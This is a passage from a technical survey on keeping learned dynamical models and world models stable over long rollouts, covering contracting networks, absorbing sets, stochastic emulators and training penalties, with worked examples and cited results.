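$$X = \begin{bmatrix} 2 & 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 2 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad X^{\top}X = \begin{bmatrix} 4 & 2 & -2 \\ 2 & 6 & 1 \\ -2 & 1 & 2 \end{bmatrix},$$

and ignore the small $\epsilon$. Then $E = (4 + 6)/2 = 5$, $A = 2/5$, $B_1 = 1/5$, $\Lambda = 1$ and $C_1 = 2$. Without inputs and biases the model is $x_{t+1} = 0.4x_t + 0.2\,\sigma(2x_t)$, whose slope lies between 0.4 and 0.8. Replacing the 1 in the middle of the top row of $X$ by 100 doesn't produce an explosive model. It raises $E$ to about 5,000, and $A$ falls to 0.04.

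Every step from $X$ to the weights is differentiable, so ordinary gradient descent can train $X$ without constraints. Researchers can also draw $X$ at random to get a contracting network and train only its output layer. The family contains all stable linear systems and several earlier classes of contracting recurrent networks. An extended matrix inequality can also limit the model's gain to a chosen $\gamma$, so that a difference between two input sequences produces an output difference at most $\gamma$ times as large. Another extension makes the model passive with respect to such differences.

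Revay and colleagues tested the networks on vibration data from an F-16 fighter. While the aircraft was on the ground, a shaker on the wing made it vibrate, and three accelerometers measured the response. The researchers trained models with about 118,000 parameters each on four recordings and tested them on three. For each acyclic REN, they also searched for the input change that the model amplified most.

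| Guaranteed limit on gain | Highest gain found | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.8 | 30.0% |
| 20 | 17.5 | 25.7% |
| 40 | 36.7 | 20.1% |
| 60 | 44.9 | 18.5% |
| 100 | 60.6 | 17.2% |
| none chosen | 91.0 | 16.2% |

With a loose limit on its gain, the REN was slightly more accurate than an LSTM, a widely used recurrent network, and typically had about a tenth of the sensitivity of a plain recurrent network. Contraction alone did not reduce accuracy here, but a tight limit on the gain nearly doubled the error. The implicit layer was useful, since an earlier contracting network without $D_{11}$ had an error of 24%, but a full $D_{11}$ did no better than the acyclic one. The test suits the method, because the effect of a damped metal structure's starting state fades anyway. None of the gains in the table is below one, so this argument alone does not show that a model's outputs can safely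 be fed back as its inputs.

A contracting network can also serve as an observer, which estimates a hidden state from measurements, even when the system itself isn't contracting. Revay and colleagues trained a REN to imitate one step of a simulated reaction–diffusion process at 51 points, given the measurement at the midpoint. Two simulations of the process from different starts stayed apart, but the observer's estimate soon converged to the true state from a wrong start. If the observer reproduced each true step exactly, the true trajectory would be one of its own trajectories, and every estimate would converge to it by contraction. With a one-step error of at most $\rho$, the remaining gap is at most a constant times $\rho/(1-\alpha)$. This method depends on measurements, which aren't available in a rollout into the future.

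### Removing the implicit layer

Solving an equation at every time step is slow, particularly on graphics processors, which are built for parallel work. *R2DN* (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2025) avoids this by setting $D_{11} = 0$ and replaces the activations with a feedforward network $\phi$ whose Lipschitz constant is at most one. Spectral normalisation of each layer is one of several ways to build such a network. The proof uses a small-gain argument. If the linear part amplifies signals from $w$ to $v$ by a factor below one and $\phi$ amplifies its input by at most one, a difference shrinks each time it travels round the loop.

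The new mapping forms $H$ by adding $C_1^{\top}C_1$ to the upper left block of $X^{\top}X + \epsilon I$ and $\mathcal{B}_1\mathcal{B}_1^{\top}$ to the lower right block. It then sets $E = \tfrac12(H_{11} + H_{22} + Y - Y^{\top})$, $A = E^{-1}H_{21}$ and $B_1 = E^{-1}\mathcal{B}_1$. For a single state and a single signal, we can check by hand that the model contracts. It does so if $|A| + |B_1C_1| < 1$, that is, if $|H_{21}| + |\mathcal{B}_1C_1| < E$. The average of $a^2$ and $b^2$ is at least $|ab|$, so the terms $C_1^2$ and $\mathcal{B}_1^2$ contribute at least $|\mathcal{B}_1C_1|$ to $E$. In the same way, the diagonal of $X^{\top}X$ contributes at least $|H_{21}|$, and $\epsilon$ makes the inequality strict.

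A small-gain condition ignores signs, so it can reject a contracting model written one way and accept the same model written another way. The model $x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t - 1.4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_t)$ contracts, since its slope is 0.5 or $-0.9$, but it fails the condition in this form because $0.5 + 1.4 = 1.9$ is above one. It passes when written as $x_{t+1} = -0.2x_t - 0.7|x_t|$, because the absolute value has Lipschitz constant one and the magnitudes of the factors add up to 0.9. Barbara and colleagues make the general point that training adjusts the linear part and $\phi$ together, so it can find such a rewriting.

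Barbara and colleagues compared R2DNs with acyclic RENs that had similar numbers of parameters. One step of inference on the F-16 task took 12.6 microseconds with an R2DN and 283 with an acyclic REN. Over five tasks, the speed-up ranged from 14.5 times, for classifying small colour images pixel by pixel, to 45.7 times, for a control task. The R2DNs' accuracy was similar overall, though slightly worse on the F-16 data and the colour images and better for the reaction–diffusion observer. All timings come from one graphics processor, on which the neuron-by-neuron calculation of an acyclic REN is especially inefficient, so the advantage on an ordinary processor may be smaller. They did not test other kinds of recurrent model or the versions with a limit on gain.

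### Models with a contracting inverse

A contracting model can satisfy every condition so far and still produce output that doesn't depend on its input. Some uses, such as working out which input produced an observed motion, require that different inputs produce clearly different outputs and that the calculation from output back to input be stable. The model $x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t + u_t$ with output $y_t = 2x_t + u_t$ is stable, but its inverse isn't. Solving for the input gives $u_t = y_t - 2x_t$, and substituting that gives $x_{t+1} = -1.5x_t + y_t$, which diverges.

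Zhang, Wang and Manchester (2025), in *Robustly Invertible Nonlinear Dynamics and the BiLipREN*, constrain a REN so that

$$\mu\|\Delta u\| \le \|\Delta y\| \le \nu\|\Delta u\|$$

for any two input sequences from the same starting state, with $0 < \mu \le \nu$. Under their matrix inequality $D_{22}$ is invertible, so the output equation can be solved for $u_t$ as in the example. The result is another REN, with $A - B_2D_{22}^{-1}C_2$ in place of $A$ and similar formulas for the other weights. The main theorem shows that the model and its inverse both contract, in the same norm $P$. The printed inequality has two constants interchanged, which swaps the gain limits of the model and the inverse but leaves both contracting. Free parameters again map to weights that satisfy it.

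The bound on the recovered input $\hat u$ shows what this guarantee is worth. If the inverse starts from a state $b$ instead of the true $a$, and a disturbance $\delta$ acts on the input, then

$$\|\hat u - u\| \le c\,|a - b| + \frac{\nu}{\mu}\|\delta\|,$$

where $c$ depends on the contraction rate, on $\mu$ and on the output equation. Zhang and colleagues fitted such a model, with $\mu = 0.1$ and $\nu = 5$, to a simulated chain of four masses joined by nonlinear springs and dampers. The disturbance can therefore grow up to 50 times, and with the constants they report, $c$ is about 450. The worst errors they found did stay below the bound. Their model recovered the force on the first mass from noisy measurements of the last one, at the cost of a somewhat larger fitting error than that of a REN constrained only to contract.

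## How can a model stay bounded without coming to rest?

Without a changing input, the contracting models of the last section settle down, and the atmosphere never does. Lorenz-96, a small test system that imitates it, shows how motion can continue forever within limits. It has $d$ variables on a ring and a constant forcing $F$:

$$\dot x_k = x_{k-1}(x_{k+1} - x_{k-2}) - x_k + F.$$

If we multiply each equation by $x_k$ and add them up, the products cancel around the ring, which leaves

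$$\tfrac12\frac{d}{dt}\|x\|^2 = -\|x\|^2 + F\sum_k x_k \le -\|x\|^2 + F\sqrt{d}\,\|x\|.$$

The right-hand side is negative whenever $\|x\|$ exceeds $F\sqrt d$, so every trajectory approaches the ball of that radius, which is 17.9 for five variables and $F = 8$. The state with every $x_k = F$ is an unstable equilibrium on the edge of the ball. Trajectories that start near it leave and keep wandering, so a model built to converge there would get the long-run behaviour wrong.

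Nearby trajectories separate inside the ball, so the realistic target is the system's long-run statistics, such as a mean, a variance or the energy at each wavelength. Li and colleagues rely on ergodicity, which means that a quantity's average along one long trajectory converges to its average over a fixed probability distribution, the invariant measure. Mathematicians have proved ergodicity for Lorenz-63, a chaotic system with three variables, but the evidence for turbulent flows is numerical. A single infinite value would make such an average meaningless, and an absorbing set rules out infinite values without forcing the state to come to rest.

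### Bounded latent spaces

Restricting the values of the latent state keeps a latent world model bounded with little extra effort. Passing each of the state's $n$ entries through tanh keeps its norm below $\sqrt n$. TD-MPC2, an agent that plans in a latent space, divides the latent vector into groups and applies a softmax to each, so the entries in each group are non-negative and sum to one. DreamerV3, an agent that learns from rollouts of its own world model, uses categorical variables, which can take only finitely many values.

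These devices prevent blow-up but leave the underlying instability in place. The map $z \mapsto 3z$ diverges from any nonzero start. With squashing it becomes $z \mapsto \tanh(3z)$, which takes 0.01 to 0.03, 0.09, 0.26, 0.66, 0.96 and 0.99. Every positive start converges to about 0.995 and every negative start to about $-0.995$, so soon only the sign of the starting value can be recovered. A discrete state can get stuck in a cycle instead. If the model always picks the most likely code and has no other memory or changing input, it must eventually return to an earlier state and then repeat the same sequence. Random sampling breaks the cycle, but the rollout can still drift into combinations of codes that the encoder never produces.

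There is little evidence on how such models behave over very long rollouts. Du and Chen (2026), in *World Models with Predictable Long-Horizon Marginals*, trained DreamerV3 on recordings from four simulated control tasks, and all its rollouts lasted the full 1,000 steps. But their test counts a rollout as failed only if a number becomes infinite or undefined, or if a latent coordinate exceeds a million. A model with a categorical state is very unlikely to fail this test, even if its images become unrealistic.

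### A safe map far from the data

Training data for a chaotic system usually lie close to its attractor, the set that trajectories approach in the long run. The data therefore don't teach a model how to return from further away. Li and colleagues add artificial examples. Their model $\hat S$ maps a state to the state one time step later, and they sample states $u$ from a distant shell and add the penalty

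$$\|\hat S(u) - \lambda u\|^2, \qquad 0 < \lambda < 1,$$

which trains the model to shrink those states by the factor $\lambda$. For Lorenz-63 they used $\lambda = 0.5$ and a shell between radii 90 and 130. The shell has to start far enough out that the shrunken state doesn't land among the data.

The extra examples did not reduce accuracy on this system. The relative one-step error was 0.00056 with the penalty and 0.00057 without it, and the error after one second was 0.026 with it and 0.030 without it. Changing $\lambda$ or the shell width made little difference. Increasing the penalty weight tenfold raised the one-step error by about half.

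Sampling a shell can't rule out a bad prediction between the samples or beyond the shell. For a guarantee, Li and colleagues blend the trained model with a safe map that only shrinks the state:

$$\hat S'(u) = \rho\,\hat S(u) + (1-\rho)\,\lambda u, \qquad \rho = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\beta(\|u\| - R)}}.$$

Near the data, $\rho$ is almost one and the trained model dominates. Beyond the transition radius $R$, $\rho$ falls exponentially. The paper calls the blended model dissipative by construction, but this also requires $\hat S(u)$ to grow more slowly than $e^{\beta\|u\|}$. A ReLU network meets this condition because its output grows at most linearly. Far enough out, the blended model then shrinks every state by a factor of nearly $\lambda$, so some ball is absorbing. The ball can be much larger than $R$, since the model may first send a state from inside the transition radius to far outside it.

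The blend also changes predictions slightly on the attractor. States there reach a norm of 30, where the safe map has a weight of about 0.0009 under the paper's Lorenz-63 settings ($R = 100$, $\beta = 0.1$). This pulls the prediction inward by roughly 0.05%, about as much as the model's one-step error. A sharper transition would reduce this effect but make the dynamics less smooth.

The harder test was Kolmogorov flow, a two-dimensional fluid driven by a fixed wave-shaped force. Its Reynolds number measures how weak viscosity is, and turbulence increases with it. At a Reynolds number of 500, a model without the penalty had a low one-step error but blew up when started slightly off the attractor, while the model with the penalty returned to it. At 5,000, the penalised model recovered from a perturbation of size around 10,000, while the unpenalised model didn't blow up but stayed away from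 the attractor after a perturbation of around 10.

A model that returns to the attractor can still get the statistics on it wrong. Their accuracy depended on the rest of the loss. At Reynolds number 40, a model trained on values alone had a 3.0% error in the rate at which viscosity removes energy. Including first derivatives in the loss cut that error to 0.2%, but raised the error in the energy of the turbulent motion from 1.4% to 2.6%.

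### A learned absorbing set

The user of that method has to choose the shell and the transition radius. Tang and colleagues learn the region together with the dynamics. Their function is $V(x) = (x - x_0)^{\top}Q(x - x_0)$, where training sets the centre $x_0$, the shape $Q$ and a level $c$. The model must satisfy

$$\nabla V^{\top} f + V - c \le 0$$

at every state. Outside the ellipsoid $V \le c$, the excess $V - c$ then shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-t}$, and no trajectory that enters the ellipsoid can leave. The projection layer that enforces this is Manek and Kolter's, with $V - c$ in place of $\alpha V$.

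Subtracting $c$ also removes the original layer's division of zero by zero. Near the centre, the gradient is close to zero and $V - c$ is close to $-c$, so the proposed velocity already satisfies the condition and the layer leaves it unchanged.

Further out but still inside the ellipsoid, the layer can act, because the condition lets $V$ rise there at a rate of at most $c - V$. In a chaotic system $V$ keeps rising and falling, so $c$ must be large enough to allow the fastest rises, which can make the ellipsoid larger than it otherwise needs to be. For example, let $V$ be the squared distance from the point $(0, 0, 38)$ in the true Lorenz-63 equations. $V$ always falls outside a ball of radius 39.2 around that point, but the condition holds at every state only if the radius is at least 48.7, which nearly doubles the ball's volume. The advantage is that one inequality covers the whole state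 space, so the layer needs no separate rules for inside and outside.

If a level $c$ satisfies the condition, so does every larger level. Prediction error alone would therefore not determine the ellipsoid's size, so Tang and colleagues add its volume to the loss.

The model was compared with the same kind of network without the layer, on 25 rollouts of 50,000 steps for each of three systems. The third system is a version of the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation reduced to eight variables.

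| System | Variables | Unconstrained rollouts that blew up | Error in energy spectrum with the layer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz-63 | 3 | 0 of 25 | 0.0007 |
| Lorenz-96 | 5 | 24 of 25 | 0.0020 |
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky, truncated | 8 | 6 of 25 | 0.0034 |

Both models stayed bounded on Lorenz-63, and the unconstrained network was slightly more accurate, with an error of 0.0006%. Tang and colleagues suggest that it didn't blow up because Lorenz-63 pulls trajectories in much more strongly than the other two systems do. The failure counts for those two systems come from networks trained on only four trajectories of 500 steps, so they may overstate how often a well-trained network would fail. The proof, like Manek and Kolter's, covers continuous time, but the rollouts used a numerical integrator with a step of 0.01.

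*ECO* adapts the idea to models that predict the next state directly. Its condition simplifies to

$$V(w_{t+1}) \le \alpha \max\big(V(w_t),\, c\big),$$

with $\alpha = 0.99$ in the experiments. Outside the ellipsoid, $V$ falls by at least 1% a step, and from inside, the next state can't leave. This is a loose demand. A state with $V = 100c$ could take about 460 steps to enter the ellipsoid.

Let $b$ be the right-hand side of the condition, and let $r$ be the offset of a prediction $\hat w$ from the centre $w_c$ of the ellipsoid. If $V(\hat w) > b$, the layer moves the prediction to

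$$\bar w = w_c + \frac{\sqrt b}{\|r\|}\,L^{-\top} r, \qquad Q = LL^{\top}.$$

This point always satisfies $V(\bar w) = b$. The paper calls the step a projection, but $\bar w$ is generally not the nearest allowed point unless the ellipsoid is a sphere. For example, let $w_c = 0$, $b = 1$ and $Q$ be diagonal with entries 1 and 4. The point $(0.6, 0.4)$ lies on the boundary, yet the formula moves it to $(0.83, 0.28)$. A prediction just outside the boundary can therefore get a large correction. Scaling $r$ by $\sqrt{b/V(\hat w)}$ would avoid the jump.

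To keep the layer differentiable, *ECO* blends $\hat w$ with $\bar w$ using a steep sigmoid, so some predictions can slightly overshoot the limit. The proof still holds as long as $\alpha$ is below 0.9913.

The tests used the full Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation on 512 grid points and Kolmogorov flow at Reynolds number 40 on a 64 by 64 grid. Without the layer, the network blew up within 2,000 steps on Kuramoto–Sivashinsky and grew to unrealistic values on Kolmogorov flow. With it, both rollouts stayed bounded, and the distance between the true and predicted energy spectra fell from 33.1 to 0.02 on Kuramoto–Sivashinsky and from 11.8 to 0.37 on Kolmogorov flow. Most of that improvement comes from comparing a bounded rollout with a diverged one, so it doesn't show how *ECO*'s model compares with other bounded models. *ECO* also describes its guarantee as the first for learned chaotic dynamics,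 although the safe map and the continuous-time layer both came earlier.

### Random models

A climate model on a coarse grid doesn't represent small eddies, so the same coarse state can lead to different next states. A deterministic model trained on squared error predicts the average of these next states, so its rollouts become too smooth. *Stable probabilistic emulation of partially observed dynamical systems* (Massy, Shamekh and colleagues, 2026) introduces a model that samples the next state instead, and proves that its rollouts stay bounded on average.

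Each draw starts at the present state $x_0$ and runs a stochastic differential equation over an artificial time $s$ from 0 to 1:

$$dX_s = b(X_s, s; x_0)\,ds + \sigma_s\,dW_s.$$

The drift $b$ is a neural network, $\sigma_s$ sets the noise level, $W_s$ is Brownian motion (a continuous random walk), and $X_1$ is the predicted next state. Massy and colleagues train $b$ on pairs of consecutive recorded states, $Y_0$ and $Y_1$. They form the noisy intermediate point $(1-s)Y_0 + sY_1 + (1-s)W_s$ and fit $b$ at that point to the target $Y_1 - Y_0 - W_s$. This is a stochastic interpolant, which is related to the diffusion models that generate images.

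Nothing in that procedure keeps a rollout bounded. The new model gets its guarantee from the form of the drift,

$$b = F + Ax + Dx + Sx,$$

which follows the pattern of Lorenz-96. The forcing $F$ is a network with bounded output. As in the stable generator of the last section, a skew-symmetric matrix $A$ only turns the state, while another matrix, here $D$, shrinks it at a rate of at least $\gamma$. The nonlinear term $S$ may redistribute the state among the variables but can't lengthen it. Only the forcing and the noise can therefore increase the squared norm, which the paper calls energy:

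$$\frac{d}{ds}\mathbb E\|X_s\|^2 \le 2\|F\|\,\mathbb E\|X_s\| - 2\gamma\,\mathbb E\|X_s\|^2 + d\sigma_s^2 \le -\gamma\,\mathbb E\|X_s\|^2 + \frac{\|F\|^2}{\gamma} + d\sigma_s^2.$$

Here $\|F\|$ stands for the largest norm that the forcing can have. Integrating from 0 to 1, with $V(x) = 1 + \|x\|^2$ and $\sigma$ for the highest noise level, gives a bound on one step of the rollout:

$$\mathbb E\big[V(X_{t+1}) \mid X_t = x\big] \le aV(x) + c, \qquad a = e^{-\gamma}, \qquad c = (1 - e^{-\gamma})\left(1 + \frac{\|F\|^2}{\gamma^2} + \frac{d\sigma^2}{\gamma}\right).$$

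Suppose the forcing has norm at most 10, the noise level is 1, the state has 40 dimensions and $\gamma = 1$. Then $a$ is about 0.37 and $c$ about 89. When the inequality is applied repeatedly, the bound on $V$ converges to $c/(1-a) = 141$, so the long-run expected squared norm is at most 140. The forcing contributes 100 of this and the noise 40. Starting from a squared norm of 10,000, the bound comes within 0.5 of its limit in ten steps.

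A bounded expectation is a weaker guarantee than an absorbing set. The noise can push the state anywhere, and an endless rollout will eventually exceed any given level. The inequality limits how often this happens. In the example, the chance that the squared norm exceeds 14,000 at a given late time is at most 1%.

The inequality also leads to the paper's main theorem, that the model has exactly one stationary distribution and converges to it from every starting state. The inequality keeps bringing rollouts back to a moderate region, where the noise lets rollouts from different starting states reach the same states, so the starting state matters less over time. The convergence is exponential, but the theorem gives no value for the rate. Because the stationary distribution is unique, the model can't represent a system that has two long-run regimes and never switches between them. The result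 extends to a constant outside push of any size, under which the model converges to a different stationary distribution. If the push varies within limits, the expected squared norm stays bounded.

The proven bound is very loose for the trained models. Massy and colleagues let the forcing reach 1,000 in each of 40 variables, so the expected squared norm could be 40 million, or a typical value of 1,000 per variable. That is about 160 times the standard deviation in the data. The proof also assumes continuous time, but the software takes between 50 and 1,600 discrete steps per draw. A long step along a purely rotational motion increases the norm of the state, as in the rotating example in the section on equilibria.

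The first experiment used Lorenz-96 with 40 variables arranged in a ring, all visible to the model. Over a million steps, an interpolant without the special drift came close to the right distribution and then diverged. The constrained model reproduced the distribution accurately, as did two simpler alternatives. One rescaled every state to the average squared norm of the data. It failed under a push of ten standard deviations to a few neighbouring variables, because the rescaling undoes the change in norm that the push causes. The other was a convolutional network, which updates every point on the ring by the same rule, using only nearby values. It had 1,665 parameters and no guarantee of boundedness, but it responded to the push as well as the constrained model, which had 3.3 million parameters.

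That network was not useful in the second experiment, where the forcing varied from place to place. The models saw 36 slow variables, while 360 hidden fast ones acted on them like noise. Massy and colleagues compared their constrained model with a diffusion model at five sizes, from about 5,000 to 490,000 parameters. The constrained model was stable at every size. The smallest diffusion models diverged, and so did the largest, even though it had the lowest validation loss. At its best size, the diffusion model matched the system's normal statistics but reacted far too strongly to a steady push. When the push oscillated and grew to ten standard deviations, the diffusion model began to diverge. The constrained model followed the true mean, although its variance became less accurate with time. The training data contained no such pushes, so they test the guarantee where a learned model is least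 reliable.

### Choosing the stationary distribution in advance

The theorem for random models guarantees that a stationary distribution exists, but this distribution depends on the trained weights and may differ from that of the data. Du and Chen instead choose the distribution before training. Their latent state follows a standard Gaussian in the long run, whatever the weights are, and a decoder learns to turn Gaussian samples into realistic observations.

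The basic step in one dimension is

$$z' = cz + \sqrt{1 - c^2}\,\varepsilon, \qquad |c| < 1,$$

with fresh Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$. If $z$ has variance one, then $z'$ has variance $c^2 + (1 - c^2) = 1$. Rotating a vector of independent standard Gaussians also leaves its distribution unchanged, so a model can combine learned rotations with steps of this kind and still preserve the Gaussian.

Actions complicate this, because repeating a single action forever can change the distribution. Suppose the action is 0 or 1 with equal probability and the next state equals the action. The states are then evenly split between 0 and 1, but always choosing 1 puts every state at 1. A model therefore has to preserve the distribution on average over the policy that collected the data, not for each action separately. Du and Chen express the random part of that policy's choice as a Gaussian vector $\alpha$,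 independent of the latent state $z$. A learned rotation mixes $z$ and $\alpha$ into two vectors, $h$ and $b$. The model applies the basic step to each entry of $h$, with a coefficient $c_i(b)$ that depends only on $b$. Because $b$ and $h$ are independent, the result is Gaussian again.

A rollout that starts from a Gaussian sample therefore has the same distribution at every step. From other starts, the distance to the Gaussian, measured by relative entropy, falls at each step to at most $c_\star^2$ times its previous value, where $c_\star$ is the largest magnitude allowed for the coefficients. In the trained models, this bound became informative only after 3,000 to 10,000 steps. At each step, the default version also replaces the entire latent state with a fresh Gaussian sample with probability 0.001. This speeds up the proven convergence but makes the rollout jump to an unrelated state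 about once every 1,000 steps.

In practice, one can estimate the long-run error without a rollout by decoding Gaussian samples and comparing them with the data. Du and Chen checked this on twelve simulated control tasks with image observations, training each type of model three times per task.

| Model | Rollouts left after 100,000 steps | Ten-step squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Preserves the Gaussian | 100% | 0.127 |
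| Same, with outputs multiplied by 1.001 | 100% | 0.127 |
| Preserves the Gaussian, no mixing of state and action | 99.99% | 0.142 |
| Ordinary Gaussian transition | 51% | 0.071 |
| Invertible network (RealNVP) | 24% | 0.112 |
| Trained on several latent steps | 34% | 0.169 |
| Penalty on the long-run distribution | 44% | 0.112 |

The first model's rollouts ended almost exactly as far from the data as predicted from the decoded Gaussian samples. The random replacements don't explain why it lost no rollouts, since a version without them also lost none on the four tasks where the researchers tried it. Exact preservation may not explain it either, since the model still lost none when the researchers multiplied its outputs by 1.001, which breaks the guarantee.

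Preserving a distribution does not ensure accurate prediction of the next state. For example, a model that never changes its state preserves every distribution. In the table, the ordinary Gaussian transition had the lowest ten-step error but lost almost half its rollouts. On the four tasks that included DreamerV3, its error was 0.002, compared with 0.121 for the preserving model, although DreamerV3 had over twice as many parameters and trained on longer sequences.

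The guarantee is also weakest when an agent uses the model to plan, because planning replaces the policy that collected the data. Du and Chen bound the resulting change by the relative entropy between the two policies, which is infinite if the new policy is deterministic. In their planning tests, the preserving model failed to produce enough usable candidate plans in 19 of 36 cases. The other models in the table each failed in at least 14 of 36, while DreamerV3 completed all 12 of its tests.

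## What do training penalties, noise and longer rollouts achieve without a guarantee?

The constructions so far restrict the functions a model can represent. A looser approach changes the training loss, the training inputs or the rollout instead of the network. It gives no guarantee about the trained model, but it works with almost any architecture, and builders of large video world models rely on it.

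### Training on several steps

A one-step loss never tests the model on its own predictions. *A Multi-step Loss Function for Robust Learning of the Dynamics* (2024) defines a loss that does. The model starts from a recorded state, receives the recorded actions and predicts $h$ steps ahead, feeding each prediction back in. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{j=1}^{h} \alpha_j\,\|\hat x(t+j) - x(t+j)\|^2,$$

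with weights $\alpha_j$ that add up to one.

In a two-step rollout, let $e_1$ be the error of the first prediction, $e_2$ the error the model would make on the second step if it started from the true state, and $J$ the model's Jacobian at that state. The second prediction is off by about $Je_1 + e_2$. One-step training reduces $e_1$ and $e_2$, but its loss does not include $J$. Two-step training also shrinks $J$ in the direction of the model's own errors, which limits their amplification, and it trains the model on inputs slightly off the recorded data. But it can also make $Je_1$ and $e_2$ cancel, which lowers the loss at the second step but may not reduce the error at the third.

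Computation grows in proportion to the horizon $h$, and gradients must pass back through every step. *Stable Motion Primitives via Imitation and Contrastive Learning* (2023) treats the steps as groups of layers in one deeper network, and notes that researchers have considered such losses hard to optimise even over short horizons. Optimisation is harder still in chaotic systems, where gradients grow exponentially with the horizon. Beyond the predictable range, the average state is the forecast with the lowest squared error, so training over a very long horizon leads the model to predict a state that stops changing.

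*Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (2021) reports that planning agents earned more reward when their models were trained with losses over up to ten steps than with a one-step loss, though the gain varied between tasks. Planning began to fail when the training horizon was too long, even though long-range predictions were more accurate.

Training on slightly longer sequences can greatly delay instability. In *Thermalizer*, Pedersen, Zanna and Bruna (2025) trained a network on four-step sequences of turbulence in a rotating two-layer fluid, and it ran for 20,000 to 50,000 steps before becoming unstable. They wanted an emulator that failed about as early as their others, so they cut the training sequences to two steps, and the new network diverged after about 4,000 steps.

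*Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control* (2026) studies another option, using a separate predictor for each number of steps ahead. This avoids feeding one prediction into the next, but a rollout that extends beyond the longest prediction horizon still has to feed predictions back in as inputs.

### Penalising the derivative

A Jacobian penalty acts directly on amplification. One version is

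$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\max(0,\ \|J(x)\| - \rho)^2\big],$$

which is zero when the model stretches no small error by more than $\rho$ at the sampled states. Computing $J$ in full is expensive for a large network. A cheaper version penalises $\|Jv\|^2$ for a random vector $v$, whose average over standard Gaussian $v$ is the sum of the squared entries of $J$. Neither version distinguishes a direction in which the model exaggerates errors from one in which the real system expands.

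Adding noise to the inputs has a similar effect without any derivatives. The model receives a recorded state plus noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ and has to predict the clean next state $y$. For small $\sigma$, the expected loss is about

$$\|f(x) - y\|^2 + \sigma^2\|J(x)\|_F^2,$$

where $\|J\|_F^2$ is that same sum of squares, plus a term that vanishes as the fit becomes exact.

A linear example shows the benefit and drawback of training with noise. Suppose the true system leaves every state unchanged and the data have standard deviation $s$ along some direction. With noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the best linear model multiplies the noisy input along that direction by $s^2/(s^2 + \sigma^2)$. If $\sigma = 0.1$, the factor is about 0.01 where $s = 0.01$, so the model removes 99% of an error that points away from the data. Noise therefore also counters the second cause of divergence,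 inputs unlike the training data. But where $s = 1$, the factor is 0.99, so the model shrinks real differences by 1% a step, and only 37% remain after 100 steps.

### Weighting fine detail

Spectral penalties discourage a model from leaving out short waves. They compare the predicted and true next states wavelength by wavelength and give short waves more weight. For example, dividing the error at each wavelength by the energy at that wavelength makes the penalty for leaving out short waves as large as the penalty for leaving out long ones, whereas the ordinary squared error barely increases when short waves are missing.

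Chattopadhyay and colleagues proposed a regularisation term to counter spectral bias. Ainslie and colleagues later found that their networks avoided blow-up partly by failing to learn the short waves, so a penalty that forced the networks to learn these waves could require a better integrator. If the penalty compares only the energy at each wavelength, a model can satisfy it even with all the waves in the wrong places.

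### What happens between the samples

These losses are averages over sampled states, so a model can be perfect at every sample and wrong elsewhere. Suppose the true system is $x(t+1) = 0.5x(t)$ and the training states are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. Consider the model

$$f(x) = 0.5x + 0.05\,(1 - \cos 20\pi x).$$

At every training state, the cosine is one and its slope is zero, so the prediction is exact and the derivative is 0.5. The one-step loss and a Jacobian penalty with $\rho = 0.9$ are therefore both zero. But a quarter of the way from one sample to the next, the derivative is 3.64. Starting from 0.1, the model correctly predicts 0.05, but then predicts 0.125 instead of 0.025. After that, its predictions keep moving within the range from about 0.049 to 0.126 forever, while the true state goes to zero.

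A two-step loss would detect this model's error, since it tests the state 0.05. It would not detect the same ripple at half the width, with $\cos 40\pi x$ in the formula, because that model is also exact at 0.05. More samples narrow the gaps between tested states, but ten samples per axis in a ten-dimensional state space makes ten billion samples.

Networks learn low frequencies first, so training rarely produces a ripple like this one. But ruling it out requires information about the states between the samples, such as a limit on how fast the derivative can change. Unlike the others, a penalty on the spectral norms of a network's layers depends only on the weights. It doesn't guarantee contraction, but multiplying the norms after training shows whether the resulting bound on the Lipschitz constant is below one.

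### Consistency over several horizons

A latent world model can apply the multi-step loss to its latent state. *Multi-Horizon Consistency as Geometry*, a small preprint by Kavya Bhand and Aadi Joshi, studies the term

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}} = \sum_{k} \|\hat z(t+k) - z(t+k)\|^2, \qquad k \in \{1, 3, 5, 10, 15, 20\},$$

where $\hat z$ comes from a rollout and $z$ from encoding the frame that actually followed. A weight $\lambda$ sets its strength. To measure expansion, Bhand and Joshi drew 240 random pairs of held-out latent states, rolled each pair forward 20 steps and divided the final distance by the initial one. Their score is the 95th percentile of these ratios.

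| Data | Expansion, $\lambda = 0$ | Expansion, $\lambda = 0.8$ | 20-step error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving-MNIST (drifting digits) | 4.96 | 1.01 | from 0.365 to 0.177 |
| Pendulum | 2.51 | 1.74 | near 0.0001 |
| CartPole | 2.96 | 3.17 | from 0.0004 to 0.0001 |
| KTH (videos of people moving) | 3.32 | 1.41 | near 0.05 |

The preprint has only weak evidence for treating a weight of 0.8 as a threshold on Moving-MNIST. Four of the six training runs at that weight scored below one, but a weight of 0.2 already gave a score of 1.04, with the same error as 0.8. Three of the six runs also used random seeds that were not used at the intermediate weights, and only one of the other three runs scored below one.

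On CartPole, the error fell while the expansion score rose slightly. A score above one may be correct for this task. In the standard simulator, a small difference in the angle of a nearly upright pole grows by a factor of about 2.4 over 20 steps under identical pushes. An accurate model has to reproduce that growth, although distances in latent space need not match physical distances.

A score below one would not certify contraction either. Up to 12 of the 240 pairs could expand by any factor without changing the score. Random pairs also tend to lie far apart, so each ratio averages the local expansion and contraction between the two states. In the ripple example, the one-step ratio is 0.5 for every pair of training states, even though the map has a slope of 3.64 between training states. The pairs also come from encoded recordings, while a long rollout can reach other states.

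Bhand and Joshi also estimate that expansion accounts statistically for 94% of the link between the weight and the error on Moving-MNIST, but they warn that this isn't evidence of cause. Another of their experiments points against a causal link. When they added noise to the latent transitions during training, the score rose from about 1.1 to around 3, but the error stayed at 0.177.

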